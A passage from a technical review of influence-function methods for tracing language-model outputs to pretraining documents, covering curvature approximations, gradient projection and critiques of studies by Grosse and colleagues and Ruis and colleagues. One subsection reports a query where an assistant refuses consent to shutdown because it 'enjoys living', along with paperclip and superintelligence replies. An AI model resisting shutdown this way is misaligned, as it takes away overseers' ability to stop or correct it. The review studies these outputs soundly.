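The correction is particularly useful for transformers, the standard architecture of language models, because they process every token in a document with the same weights. The document's gradient is therefore a sum over tokens. For 512 tokens, the average square of this sum along some direction is 512 times that of a single token's contribution if the contributions are independent, and 512² times if they are identical. Contributions linked to a document's topic may be similar from token to token, while those linked to grammar may vary. Grosse and colleagues fit $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then use whole-document gradients in step 4, so the curvature along each direction includes the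 correlations between tokens.

EK-FAC has to store both sets of eigenvectors and one curvature value per weight. For the example layer, this is about 352 million numbers, or 5.25 times the number of weights.

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC, LiSSA and the gradient dot product with the PBRF, the quantity that the damped score approximates. They tested small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, using 500 training examples for each comparison. EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated with the PBRF about equally well, and both did better than the dot product. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several queries. On the language model, the top documents by dot product had no noticeable relation to the query, while those by EK-FAC clearly shared words with it. These results support including curvature, but the PBRF for the language model was itself an approximation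 that came from many steps of further optimisation.

Treating the layers as independent has a side benefit. The score becomes a sum over layers, and since a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, it is also a sum over tokens:

$$\text{score}(z, q) = \sum_{\text{layers } l}\; \sum_{\text{tokens } t} \nabla \ell_l(q)^{\top} (\hat{G}_l + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \ell_{l,t}(z)$$

Researchers use this to highlight the part of a document that contributes most to its influence score. The highlighted token is usually the one before the important word, since the update happens while the model predicts the next token. The highlighting can also mislead, because a model may gather information about a whole sentence at its full stop, which is then highlighted instead of the relevant words.

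### Projected gradients

EK-FAC keeps gradients at full size, so a new query usually requires recomputing every document's gradient. Projection methods shrink the gradients enough to store them. They multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix with far fewer rows than columns, which approximately preserves dot products between gradients.

TRAK projects each gradient in this way, down to perhaps 4,096 numbers, and estimates curvature in the smaller space from the outer products of the projected training gradients. The resulting matrix has only about 17 million entries, so a computer can invert it directly. TRAK also averages its results over several trained models to reduce the effect of randomness in training.

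For the example layer, however, an ordinary random matrix with 4,096 rows would have about $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ entries. LoGra avoids this by using the outer-product structure of the gradient. It projects the inputs $a$ and the output gradients $s$ separately, for instance to 64 numbers each, and multiplies the results to get 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices together have only about 1.3 million entries. At this size, the gradients of five million documents for this layer would take up about 82 gigabytes, and researchers could compare them with new queries at any time.

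TrackStar also works with compressed gradients. *Under the Influence* describes TrackStar's curvature estimate as the autocorrelation of the gradients of both training documents and queries, in separate blocks. Including the queries reduces the weight of any gradient component that many of them share. For example, if every query uses the same question template, the component due to the template counts for less, which should remove some surface similarity.

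Projection discards some directions, which can then no longer affect the score. For the example layer, a projection to 4,096 numbers keeps one dimension in about 16,000. *Under the Influence* compresses gradients for all the influence methods it tests, including K-FAC, so its K-FAC results may not apply to K-FAC with full-size gradients.

### Following the training run

All the methods so far, except TracIn with several checkpoints, look only at the finished model, so they can miss documents that mattered early in training. Unrolling methods follow a document's effect through the training run. If the document appears at step $k$, giving it extra weight $\varepsilon$ in that step's loss changes the parameters by $-\varepsilon \eta_k \nabla \ell(z, \theta_k)$. Each later step of plain gradient descent multiplies this change by $(I - \eta_t H_t)$, where $H_t$ is the curvature at step $t$. The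 change at the end of training is then

$$\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon \left[\prod_{t > k} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \eta_k \nabla \ell(z, \theta_k)$$

with the latest step on the left of the product.

MAGIC computes this derivative exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. It must reproduce the run, including the order of the data, and repeat the backward calculation for each query. SOURCE reduces the computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and average gradients as constant within each segment. It can then use one EK-FAC approximation per segment instead of the curvature at every step.

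These methods should come closer to the leave-one-out effect because they don't assume that training reached a minimum and don't use only the final parameters. But *Under the Influence* leaves them out because they don't scale well to many queries.

### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions, from a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, avoid inverting a curvature matrix. The procedure starts from the trained parameters and takes many small, noisy steps, while the training loss and a penalty keep the parameters close to their starting values. At each sampled set of parameters, it records the loss on every document and on the query. A document's score is the covariance of its loss with the query's loss across the samples. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training on the document should also lower the query's loss.

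This is closely related to the classical score. Near a minimum with curvature $H$, the samples roughly follow a normal distribution whose covariance is proportional to $H^{-1}$. Small changes in the two losses are $\nabla \ell(z)^{\top} \Delta\theta$ and $\nabla \ell(q)^{\top} \Delta\theta$, so

$$\text{Cov}\big(\ell(z), \ell(q)\big) \;\propto\; \nabla \ell(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

Where the loss is not a simple bowl, the covariance also reflects effects that a single gradient misses. The method stores only a list of losses and can include all the model's parameters. But it must run the model on every document for every sample, and its estimates are noisy. With 100 independent samples, two unrelated losses will typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, which could easily hide the small effect of one document among millions.

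### The pipeline of Ruis and colleagues

Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They first fitted the curvature to 100,000 documents spread evenly through pretraining. This produced about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model and about 320 billion for the larger one. They used a damping factor of 0.1, as Grosse and colleagues did.

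Finding the eigenvectors of such large matrices takes a lot of computation, because the work grows with the cube of the matrix's size. Ruis and colleagues therefore divided each covariance matrix into blocks along its diagonal, set all entries outside the blocks to zero, and decomposed each block separately. They used two blocks for the 7-billion-parameter model and four for the 35-billion-parameter model. Using four blocks reduces the work to a sixteenth but ignores correlations between blocks.

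Even so, the gradients took more compute than the curvature. Computing them for an entire pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and repeating this for each query would multiply the total. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this. One was to compute influence only for the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute but, like any keyword search, misses relevant documents that use different words.

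The other way is query batching, which Ruis and colleagues used. A document's gradient does not depend on the query, so researchers can compute it once, compare it with all the queries, and then discard it. Ruis and colleagues scored five million documents for 100 queries per model: 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 controls.

Batching requires keeping the query gradients in memory, and each is as large as the part of the model under study. Storing a low-rank approximation, which represents a large matrix as the product of two thin ones, reduces the memory needed. At rank 32, the gradient for the example layer takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million. Grosse and colleagues found that the approximation caused negligible error in the scores of their 52-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues computed the approximation with a faster, randomised algorithm.

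To check the shortcuts, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They scored 4,656 training documents for 32 queries, with and without each shortcut, and calculated the Pearson correlation with the full computation:

| Shortcuts | Correlation with full EK-FAC |
|---|---|
| Low-rank query gradients | 0.96 |
| Low-rank query gradients, faster algorithm | 0.96 |
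| The same, with two blocks per covariance matrix | 0.95 |
| The same, with four blocks per covariance matrix | 0.93 |

They also compared their own code with a public implementation of EK-FAC. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.993, and on average about 47 of the top 50 documents were the same.

These checks make a serious programming error unlikely and show that the shortcuts preserve most of the signal on a small model. They are weaker evidence that the final rankings are accurate. The "full" computation also uses EK-FAC, so the correlations cannot reveal errors that both versions share, such as those from treating layers as independent. The larger Cohere model, which used four blocks, has about 280 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Even with a correlation of 0.93 over all documents, the very top of the ranking, the part that people read, could still change.

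The pipeline covers only the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. It holds the attention layers, which move information between tokens, fixed. This could matter especially for reasoning. To compute a slope, for example, the model has to copy coordinates from the question into the right places, and earlier research has found that attention does some kinds of copying. If a document taught the model to do this through its attention layers, the scores would miss its contribution. Ruis and colleagues suggest investigating how attention relates to the low influence of individual documents on reasoning.

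### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

The replies in the study came from fine-tuned models, but the documents came from the pretraining data, so a score that connects the two has to account for both stages of training.

Let $\theta_b$ be the parameters of the base model after pretraining and $\theta_f$ the parameters after fine-tuning. Extra weight on a pretraining document moves $\theta_b$ at the rate $-(G_b + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_b)$, where $G_b$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss. Since fine-tuning starts from $\theta_b$, moving that starting point also moves $\theta_f$. If the matrix $J = d\theta_f / d\theta_b$ describes how the change carries over, the multi-stage score is

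$$\text{score}(z, q) = \nabla \ell(q, \theta_f)^{\top}\, J\, (G_b + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta_b)$$

The form of $J$ depends on the fine-tuning procedure. Suppose fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_b \rVert^2$ for moving away from the base model. Differentiating the condition for a minimum, as in the original derivation, gives

$$J = \alpha\, (H_f + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

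where $H_f$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. With $\alpha = 1$, a change along a direction with curvature 0.01 survives almost intact, at 99 per cent of its size. Along a direction with curvature 9, only a tenth survives, because the fine-tuning data largely determine where the model ends up.

Ruis and colleagues set $J$ to the identity matrix, which assumes that fine-tuning leaves changes from pretraining intact. They took the query gradients from the fine-tuned model, and the document gradients and curvature from the base model. This assumption is reasonable if fine-tuning is light and mostly builds on existing skills, which is their reason for leaving out the fine-tuning data. It is less convincing for features that fine-tuning strongly shapes, such as the layout of a reply, because the score overstates the remaining effect of pretraining documents.

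Grosse and colleagues instead took replies from a fine-tuned assistant but computed all the gradients on pretrained models, which were also smaller than the model behind the assistant. They interpret the results as showing which documents helped put a reply in the model's initial repertoire, not why the assistant chose it over another.

### Whether better curvature gives better scores

A more accurate Hessian might not make the influence score more useful, since the score already rests on questionable assumptions. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough that the exact Hessian could be computed. The networks classified 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits and were trained on 1,617 of them.

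Hong and colleagues measured the quality of the attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score. This involves training models on random subsets of the data, using the attribution scores to predict each model's output, and calculating the rank correlation between predicted and real outputs. They used 100 subsets, each with half of the training images, and trained on each subset 50 times with different random seeds, for a total of about 5,000 training runs for each setting.

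More accurate curvature generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton Hessian did best, followed by the Gauss–Newton Hessian with independent layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The differences between methods narrowed as training approached convergence.

The table splits the difference between the exact Hessian and K-FAC into four steps for an eight-layer network. For each step, it gives the share of the added curvature error, then the share of the lost attribution quality.

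| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Treating layers as independent | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Kronecker directions (EK-FAC) | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| Products of eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data. The negative figure means that the scores improved slightly.)

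Hong and colleagues emphasise the last step, which EK-FAC's correction avoids. It was the largest source of curvature error after 10 and 100 epochs, but not after 1,000. The size of the curvature error that a step adds is also a poor guide to how much the step reduces attribution quality. After 10 epochs, moving to the Gauss–Newton Hessian added very little error but accounted for most of the loss in quality. After 1,000 epochs, nearly half of the loss came from treating the layers as independent, which EK-FAC also does.

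This last result could be a problem for language models, since interactions between layers grew stronger in deeper networks. But Hong and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, in simple networks, interactions between blocks of parameters become relatively weaker as the number of possible outputs grows. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while the networks in this experiment chose among ten digits. The experiment included no transformers and used no damping, so it cannot show which effect is stronger in language models. *Under the Influence* compared K-FAC with EK-FAC on language models, using compressed gradients, and found no clear benefit from correcting the eigenvalues.

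### How far the methods agree

The choice of attribution method would matter less if different methods gave similar rankings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

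One comparison tested whether two methods rate the same documents as similar to one another. Gradient methods agreed strongly with each other, as did embedding methods. Agreement on how to rank documents for a given query was weaker, and was clear only among the embedding methods. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. These patterns were fairly stable across models and datasets.

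Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, only the pairing of word overlap with embeddings exceeded 65 per cent.

They report that gradient similarity and a method with a Hessian correction did well on this test despite negligible rank correlation, and suggest that one method might substitute for the other. This is doubtful because, for each query, their predictor has only one input, the difference between two documents' scores, so in effect it can only follow the first method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75 per cent implies a substantial rank correlation for that query, of about 0.5 or −0.5 on Kendall's measure (the share of pairs that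 two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders). The average could still be near zero if the correlation is positive for some queries and negative for others, but anyone substituting the method that needs less compute would then have to know when to reverse its ranking.

The Hessian method in this comparison also used a shortcut instead of EK-FAC. The shortcut inverts a separate curvature matrix for each training example and averages the results. The low correlation between the rankings is therefore weak evidence about how EK-FAC compares with gradient similarity.

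The disagreement between families is more informative. When Schoenegger and Roth read the documents that each method placed close together, they found that BM25 often grouped documents by repeated instructions and prompt templates, while gradient and embedding methods more often grouped them by the structure of the answer. On mathematics data, one gradient-based group consisted of solutions that split a problem into smaller parts, as the test example did. Such a group could reflect a shared method of reasoning or merely a shared layout. Schoenegger and Roth also advise choosing both methods from the same family when using one that takes little compute to narrow down a corpus for one that takes more. The word-overlap filter that Grosse and colleagues tried is from a different family than the influence method it was paired with.

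## What the top-ranked documents look like

For each query, influence functions rank the documents from the one that most raises the log-probability of the reply to the one that most lowers it. Five million documents are too many to read, so researchers read the top few hundred and sometimes the bottom few hundred. How much they learn depends on how much of the influence those documents account for and on how they judge relevance.

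### How much influence sits at the top

Grosse and colleagues were the first to read such rankings for large language models. Until then, the largest models analysed with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and scored 512-token passages from the pretraining data. Their queries included simple facts, code, mathematical word problems and conversations in which an AI assistant plays a role.

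For most queries, the highest scores followed a power law with exponent $\alpha$, meaning that the number of passages scoring above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-(\alpha-1)}$. (The paper's formula has $\alpha$ where $\alpha - 1$ belongs, judging by its remarks about the spread of the scores.) For a query in which an assistant refuses to be shut down, the exponent was 2.28, so doubling $x$ leaves about 41 per cent of the passages. A few passages therefore have far more influence than the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages held between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

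One per cent of five million passages is 50,000, far more than anyone reads. Each passage also has only a small effect in absolute terms. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted on the largest model, no passage scored above 1 nat, while the replies contained many more nats than that. They conclude that the model learned these replies from many passages together.

### Deciding whether a document is relevant

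Relevance is easiest to judge when the reply is a quotation. Grosse and colleagues gave the models six famous passages to complete, and the top-ranked training passages always contained the exact text. So the method can find memorised text, at least in clear cases. But memorised text can score very low. The best match for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored 0.009, against 0.452 for the best match for the Gettysburg Address. One likely reason is that the model already predicts Tolstoy's line almost perfectly, so training on another copy would change the model very little.

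For other replies, a person has to judge how a document relates to the query. Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers to summarise the top passages for seven queries and interpret how each passage related to its query. The workers found most of the passages relevant. But asking them to interpret a relationship suggests that there is one, and a willing reader can connect almost any two texts. A stricter test would mix random passages with the top-ranked ones without telling the workers which were which.

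Language models are no more reliable as judges. Ruis and colleagues had Command R+, a larger Cohere model, label the top 500 documents for each reasoning query with keywords from a list. It labelled almost every document "reasoning traces", so the researchers discarded that label. The remaining counts are also hard to interpret. Twenty slope queries with 500 documents each give 10,000 query-document pairs, but for the smaller model the label "other types of maths" appears 10,787 times, so some pairs must have been counted more than once. "Similar formatting" appears 4,675 times, more often than "math that calculates the slope between two numbers" (2,490) or code that does so (1,633).

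Researchers also filter the rankings before they read them. Grosse and colleagues noticed that passages often looked irrelevant when nearly all their influence came from a handful of tokens. They measured this with the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

where $a_t$ is the influence of token $t$, and set aside passages with a ratio above 2/3. If the influence comes equally from two tokens, the ratio is 0.71 and the passage goes. With three tokens it is 0.58 and the passage stays. They don't know whether the discarded passages reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence. If the influence is real, the filter hides some of the matches that depend only on wording, and the rest of the ranking looks more meaningful than it is.

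Ruis and colleagues instead divided each score by the length of the document's gradient to filter out some of the noise. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also uses normalised scores, to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. Neither the token filter nor normalising guarantees that the top documents contain what the researcher is looking for. In the controlled tests in *Under the Influence*, the top examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study.

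### How the matches change with model size

Grosse and colleagues found that influential passages for small models tend to share short strings of words with the query, while those for large models tend to share its subject or theme. The table gives some of their examples, with the influence score in brackets.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a deal to trade some harm for more helpfulness | A comment on parody with the phrase "a race to the bottom", which is also in the reply (0.681) | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's objectives (0.126) |
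| An assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the reply mentions (2.570) | A satire on Brexit (0.096) |
| An assistant plans how to make many paperclips | The word "paper", over and over (0.910) | An article on machines that become self-aware (0.075) |
| Code for a binary search, with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | A binary search in Java, with ordinary names (0.015) |

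Some of these examples are more striking than the rankings as a whole. Grosse and colleagues chose the Java program and the article on self-aware machines as illustrations, and these came third and fourth in their respective rankings. The Bieber query gives better evidence because they describe the top 50 passages for each model. For the small model, all 50 contained keywords from the query but had no deeper connection to it. For the large model, they included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

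The scores are also lower for the large model. If they are taken at face value, another copy of the Nickelback post would make the small model's reply 13 times as likely, while another copy of the Brexit satire would make the large model's reply 10 per cent more likely.

Queries about simple facts are an exception to the pattern. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", even the smallest model's top-ranked passages often contained the fact itself.

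Because EK-FAC gives a separate score for each layer, Grosse and colleagues could also rank passages by influence on only part of the network. When they used only the upper or lower third of the largest model's layers, the top passages for the inflation query contained the words "consumer price index". When they used only the middle third, the top passage didn't contain the phrase but discussed the trade deficit, consumer confidence and personal income. So passages can rank highly for shared wording in some layers and for shared subject in others, and a ranking from all the layers mixes the two.

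### Whether influence follows wording or meaning

Ruis and colleagues write that Grosse and colleagues found larger models rely on data more abstractly related to the reply. Someone who looked mainly at the smallest model could just as easily cite the same paper as evidence of the opposite, that influence depends on surface wording.

The best evidence that influence depends on meaning comes from translation, because this test doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of relevance. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, the shutdown query and "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen". They then scored the same passages against Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with each increase in model size. Shared English words cannot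 explain this, although the test covers only two queries and twenty passages per model.

The best evidence on how wording affects influence comes from an experiment with invented facts. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", with the name as the completion. Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences that were not in the training data and calculated how much influence each would have. Rewording the fact made little difference as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply. Removing the description from this version did not change the influence, so what remained came from the name alone.

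Translation showed the same asymmetry. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, one passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. With the order reversed it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. (Grosse and colleagues say that reversal reduces the influence at least tenfold, but in this example the reduction is about fourfold.)

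They suggest this happens because a model uses its lower layers to represent the words it has already read and its upper layers to work out its detailed predictions. Training on text where the name comes first would then change how the lower layers represent the name, which doesn't help the upper layers predict it. They also warn that the experiment measures influence functions, not training itself, so a full training run might still teach the model to use a fact in both directions.

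In the largest model, influence survives rewording and, to some extent, translation, so simple word matching can't explain it. But influence still depends on word order, so the model's representation of the fact isn't fully abstract. In the smallest model, surface wording explains most of the examples apart from simple facts.

### The assistant that refuses to be shut down

In the shutdown query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. The model could produce this reply by imitating stories or, at the other extreme, by planning how to achieve its goals and treating shutdown as an obstacle.

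For the largest model, most of the top passages were science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living being and often wants to preserve itself. The highest-ranked passage was the scene with the lonely ship's computer. The next showed a man dying of thirst in a desert and confronting a snake. A separate search, restricted to passages that shared keywords with the query, found a comic dialogue between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme in these texts, the desire to keep living or operating when faced with an end. This theme is clear in the computer story, but the reader has to infer it in the desert scene, and many dramatic passages would fit it equally well. The translation test is firmer evidence, since the top English passages also influenced the Korean and Turkish versions of the reply in the larger models.

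The top-ranked documents for two similar replies, the paperclip plan and one in which the assistant says it wants to become superintelligent, were almost entirely articles about the dangers of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues infer that the assistant was imitating descriptions of such systems. If the replies came from planning, they would expect to find passages about complex plans, but they found none. They call this only weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might come from so many passages that no single one ranks highly.

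### Answers to facts and answers to sums

Ruis and colleagues asked whether the top-ranked documents contain the answer. If a model retrieves the steps of a calculation the same way it retrieves a fact, documents with those steps should rank highly.

Ruis and colleagues used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions for the 7-billion-parameter model were 20 on two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 on slopes. The 35-billion-parameter model answered the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. On a larger set of 100 questions per reasoning task, the models had got at least 80 per cent right. The factual questions were chosen so that each model got half of them wrong.

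They searched the top 100 documents for keywords and read the matches, then had Command R+ look for answers in the top 500 and checked what it found. For reasoning questions, they also accepted answers whose steps were split across documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. They then searched more of the sample to see whether documents containing the answers existed at all.

| | 7B, factual | 7B, reasoning | 35B, factual | 35B, reasoning |
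|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 7.4% | 30% | 0% |
| Documents found with an answer (for reasoning, with the answer to a step) | 73 | 43 | 17 | 7 |
| Of these, in the top 1,000 | 35 | 9 | 15 | 4 |

The 7.4 per cent doesn't match the text of the paper, which reports answers to two of the 40 reasoning questions, or 5 per cent. The larger model has fewer answers than the smaller one, probably because its factual questions were more obscure.

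The top-ranked documents differ greatly between factual and reasoning questions. For the question about the world's tallest mountain, the top document was a trivia list containing the question and its answer, and the documents at ranks 4, 6 and 7 also contained the answer. For the calculation (5 − 3) × 12, the document at rank 2 was a worksheet on the order of operations, and one of its solutions requires working out 5 − 3. But this worksheet was in the top 10 for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which involve other calculations, so its rank seems to come from something more general, such as the method or the layout.

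The last two rows of the table are less one-sided. A random document has a 0.02 per cent chance of being in the top 1,000, but 9 of the 43 documents with reasoning steps (about 21 per cent) were there. The totals probably include documents found by searching the top ranks, which would inflate the shares for both facts and reasoning. Even so, documents with reasoning steps have some relevance to the model's replies, though they reach the top less often than documents with facts do.

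Part of this difference could come from the form of the replies. Much of a reply about Mount Everest is its name and height, so a document with those facts affects a large part of the reply. In a slope calculation, only a few tokens are the results of sums, so a document that taught the model 25 − 47 = −22 could make that result much more likely and still have little effect on the whole reply. Scoring only the tokens that give the result of each step would be a fairer test of retrieval.

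### Procedures and code

Documents that show how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues found 20 different documents of this kind, 7 with code and 13 with equations. One was a JavaScript function that computes `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)`, and another was a multiple-choice question with that formula as the correct answer.

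These documents appeared 38 times in the smaller model's rankings and 51 times in the larger model's, or about two or three times per question. Most of the top 100 for each question must therefore be something else, unless the manual search missed many. Still, two in 100 is a lot for a rare topic. If one document in 10,000 explained how to compute a slope, a random selection of 100 would contain one only about 1 per cent of the time. The same few documents also recur across questions with different numbers. Either a general method learned by the model or shared formatting could explain this, and the rankings alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

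Ruis and colleagues also compared the sources of the top documents with the make-up of the pretraining data. In the top 50 for reasoning questions, documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much discussion of programming, were 50 times as common as in the pretraining data for the smaller model and 62 times as common for the larger one. Between ranks 5,000 and 50,000, other code was about twice as common as in the pretraining data for reasoning questions, and half as common for factual questions. Wikipedia was five to six times as common in the top 50 for factual questions as in the pretraining data.

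Code is just as over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that make the replies less likely, as it is at the top. It is also over-represented for control questions that need no reasoning, so the rankings do not establish that code teaches models to reason. Code has strong effects on these replies in both directions, but the counts do not show whether removing it would make the models better or worse at mathematics.

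### How much each document contributes

Ruis and colleagues added up the documents' positive influence per nat of each reply. At every depth of the ranking, the total was usually lower for reasoning questions than for factual ones. The influence of documents at the same rank also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model. They infer that the models draw on a more general set of documents when reasoning and depend less on each one.

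The choice of questions could produce some of this pattern by itself. The 20 slope questions differ only in their numbers, while the factual questions range from the symbol for gold to the villain in *Othello*, so the factual scores would vary more in any case. Reasoning replies are also longer, so their scores are averaged over more tokens and are less noisy. Scores per nat are unstable for short factual replies to which the model gives a probability near 1.

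In the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the positive influence for reasoning than for facts. The opposite would be expected if reasoning drew on a broader set of documents, because its influence should then be more evenly distributed across the ranking. Ruis and colleagues suggest as an explanation that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. They also consider that the result may be noise, since the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the question.

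### Documents outside the sample

Ruis and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own conclusion. They scored 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so the models may retrieve their reasoning steps from documents too rare to appear in the sample. The top-ranked documents would then be only the most influential of a set that mattered little.

How likely this is depends on how many such documents exist. If the sample contains a fraction $f$ of the corpus, the chance that it includes at least one of $m$ documents is $1 - (1-f)^m$. If the corpus has 2.5 trillion tokens, $f$ is one in a thousand, and the chance is 1 per cent with 10 decisive documents for a question, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. The study has 60 reasoning questions, so if each depended on its own 10 documents, the sample would probably contain a decisive document for at most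 one of them.

The power law makes the problem worse. When influence falls with rank as $\text{rank}^{-s}$, the top document in a sample of one in a thousand would be at about rank 1,000 in the full corpus, and the true top document would score about $1000^s$ times as much. The exponent of 2.28 for the shutdown query corresponds to $s = 1/(2.28 - 1) \approx 0.78$, which gives a factor of about 220. The power law may well break down before that point, and the exponent comes from another model and another kind of query, but the calculation shows that the top document in a sample can be much less influential than the top document in the corpus. A steeper decline widens this gap, so if the steeper decline Ruis and colleagues found for reasoning in the larger model isn't noise, the objection is slightly more serious for reasoning than for facts.

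Ruis and colleagues think the objection is probably wrong. They point out that the top documents are clearly relevant, and that the sample contains answers to many reasoning steps that don't rank highly. They also cite the correlation between scores for similar questions and the contrast with control questions. All of this evidence comes from the sample, so it can show that ordinary documents have some shared influence, but it can't rule out that rarer documents have more.

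The point about answers is the most useful, but its strength depends on the task. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained answers to individual steps, but those answers did not reach the top 500, which is good evidence against simple retrieval. For slopes and linear equations together, the search found only three such steps. The rankings for these tasks can hardly show that a model does not use documents containing the answers, because most of those documents are missing from the sample.

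Their last argument is that a model is unlikely to depend on rare documents for something as simple as subtracting and multiplying small numbers. This is convincing for complete solutions. There are about 65 million ways to choose two points with two-digit coordinates, and the models solve at least 80 per cent of such problems, so they cannot have memorised a worked solution to each. The argument is less convincing for single steps, because there are only 8,100 subtractions of one two-digit number from another, and a corpus of trillions of tokens could easily contain all of them many times. A model could learn the general procedure for slopes from a few pages of code and still recall 25 − 47 = −22 from memory. Researchers could test this by searching the whole corpus for documents that contain the individual steps and computing influence scores for those documents alone.

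## Correlating influence scores across prompts

Reading the top few hundred documents leaves almost all of the five million scores unused. An influence profile is the list of influence scores that one query gives to every document in a fixed set. The profile correlation of two queries is the Pearson correlation between their profiles over the same documents:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i \big(s_1(z_i) - \bar{s}_1\big)\big(s_2(z_i) - \bar{s}_2\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \big(s_1(z_i) - \bar{s}_1\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \big(s_2(z_i) - \bar{s}_2\big)^2}}$$

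Here $s_1(z_i)$ and $s_2(z_i)$ are the scores of document $z_i$ for the two queries, with averages $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_2$. Two slope questions with different points have a correlation near 1 if the documents that make one reply more likely also make the other more likely, in about the same proportions. The correlation is near 0 if one question's scores can't be predicted from the other's.

This measure is attractive because nobody has to judge whether a document is relevant, but the correlation contains no information about the documents' content.

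### What the correlation measures

Ruis and colleagues use profile correlations without deriving what they measure. The derivation below is our own.

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the two queries, and $g_z$ the gradient of a document. The first query's score for the document is $g_1^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$. Only $g_z$ changes from one document to the next, so the covariance of the two profiles depends on the covariance matrix $C$ of the document gradients:

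$$\text{Cov}(s_1, s_2) = g_1^{\top} H^{-1}\, C\, H^{-1} g_2$$

For a model trained on log-probability, $C$ is roughly proportional to $H$ if the model's predictions match the statistics of its training text and the average gradient is near zero. The constant of proportionality cancels in a correlation. Replacing $C$ with $H$ removes one of the two inverses and gives

$$r \approx \frac{g_1^{\top} H^{-1} g_2}{\sqrt{g_1^{\top} H^{-1} g_1}\,\sqrt{g_2^{\top} H^{-1} g_2}}$$

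The profile correlation is therefore roughly the cosine similarity of the two queries' gradients after curvature correction. The numerator of that cosine is the influence score the first query would have on the second if the first were a training document. So a high correlation means that training the model on one reply would make the other more likely.

With damping $\lambda$, a direction with curvature $c$ has weight $c/(c+\lambda)^2$ instead of $1/c$. This weight is largest where $c = \lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight is 2.5 at a curvature of 0.1, but only about 0.1 at a curvature of 0.001 and 0.01 at a curvature of 100.

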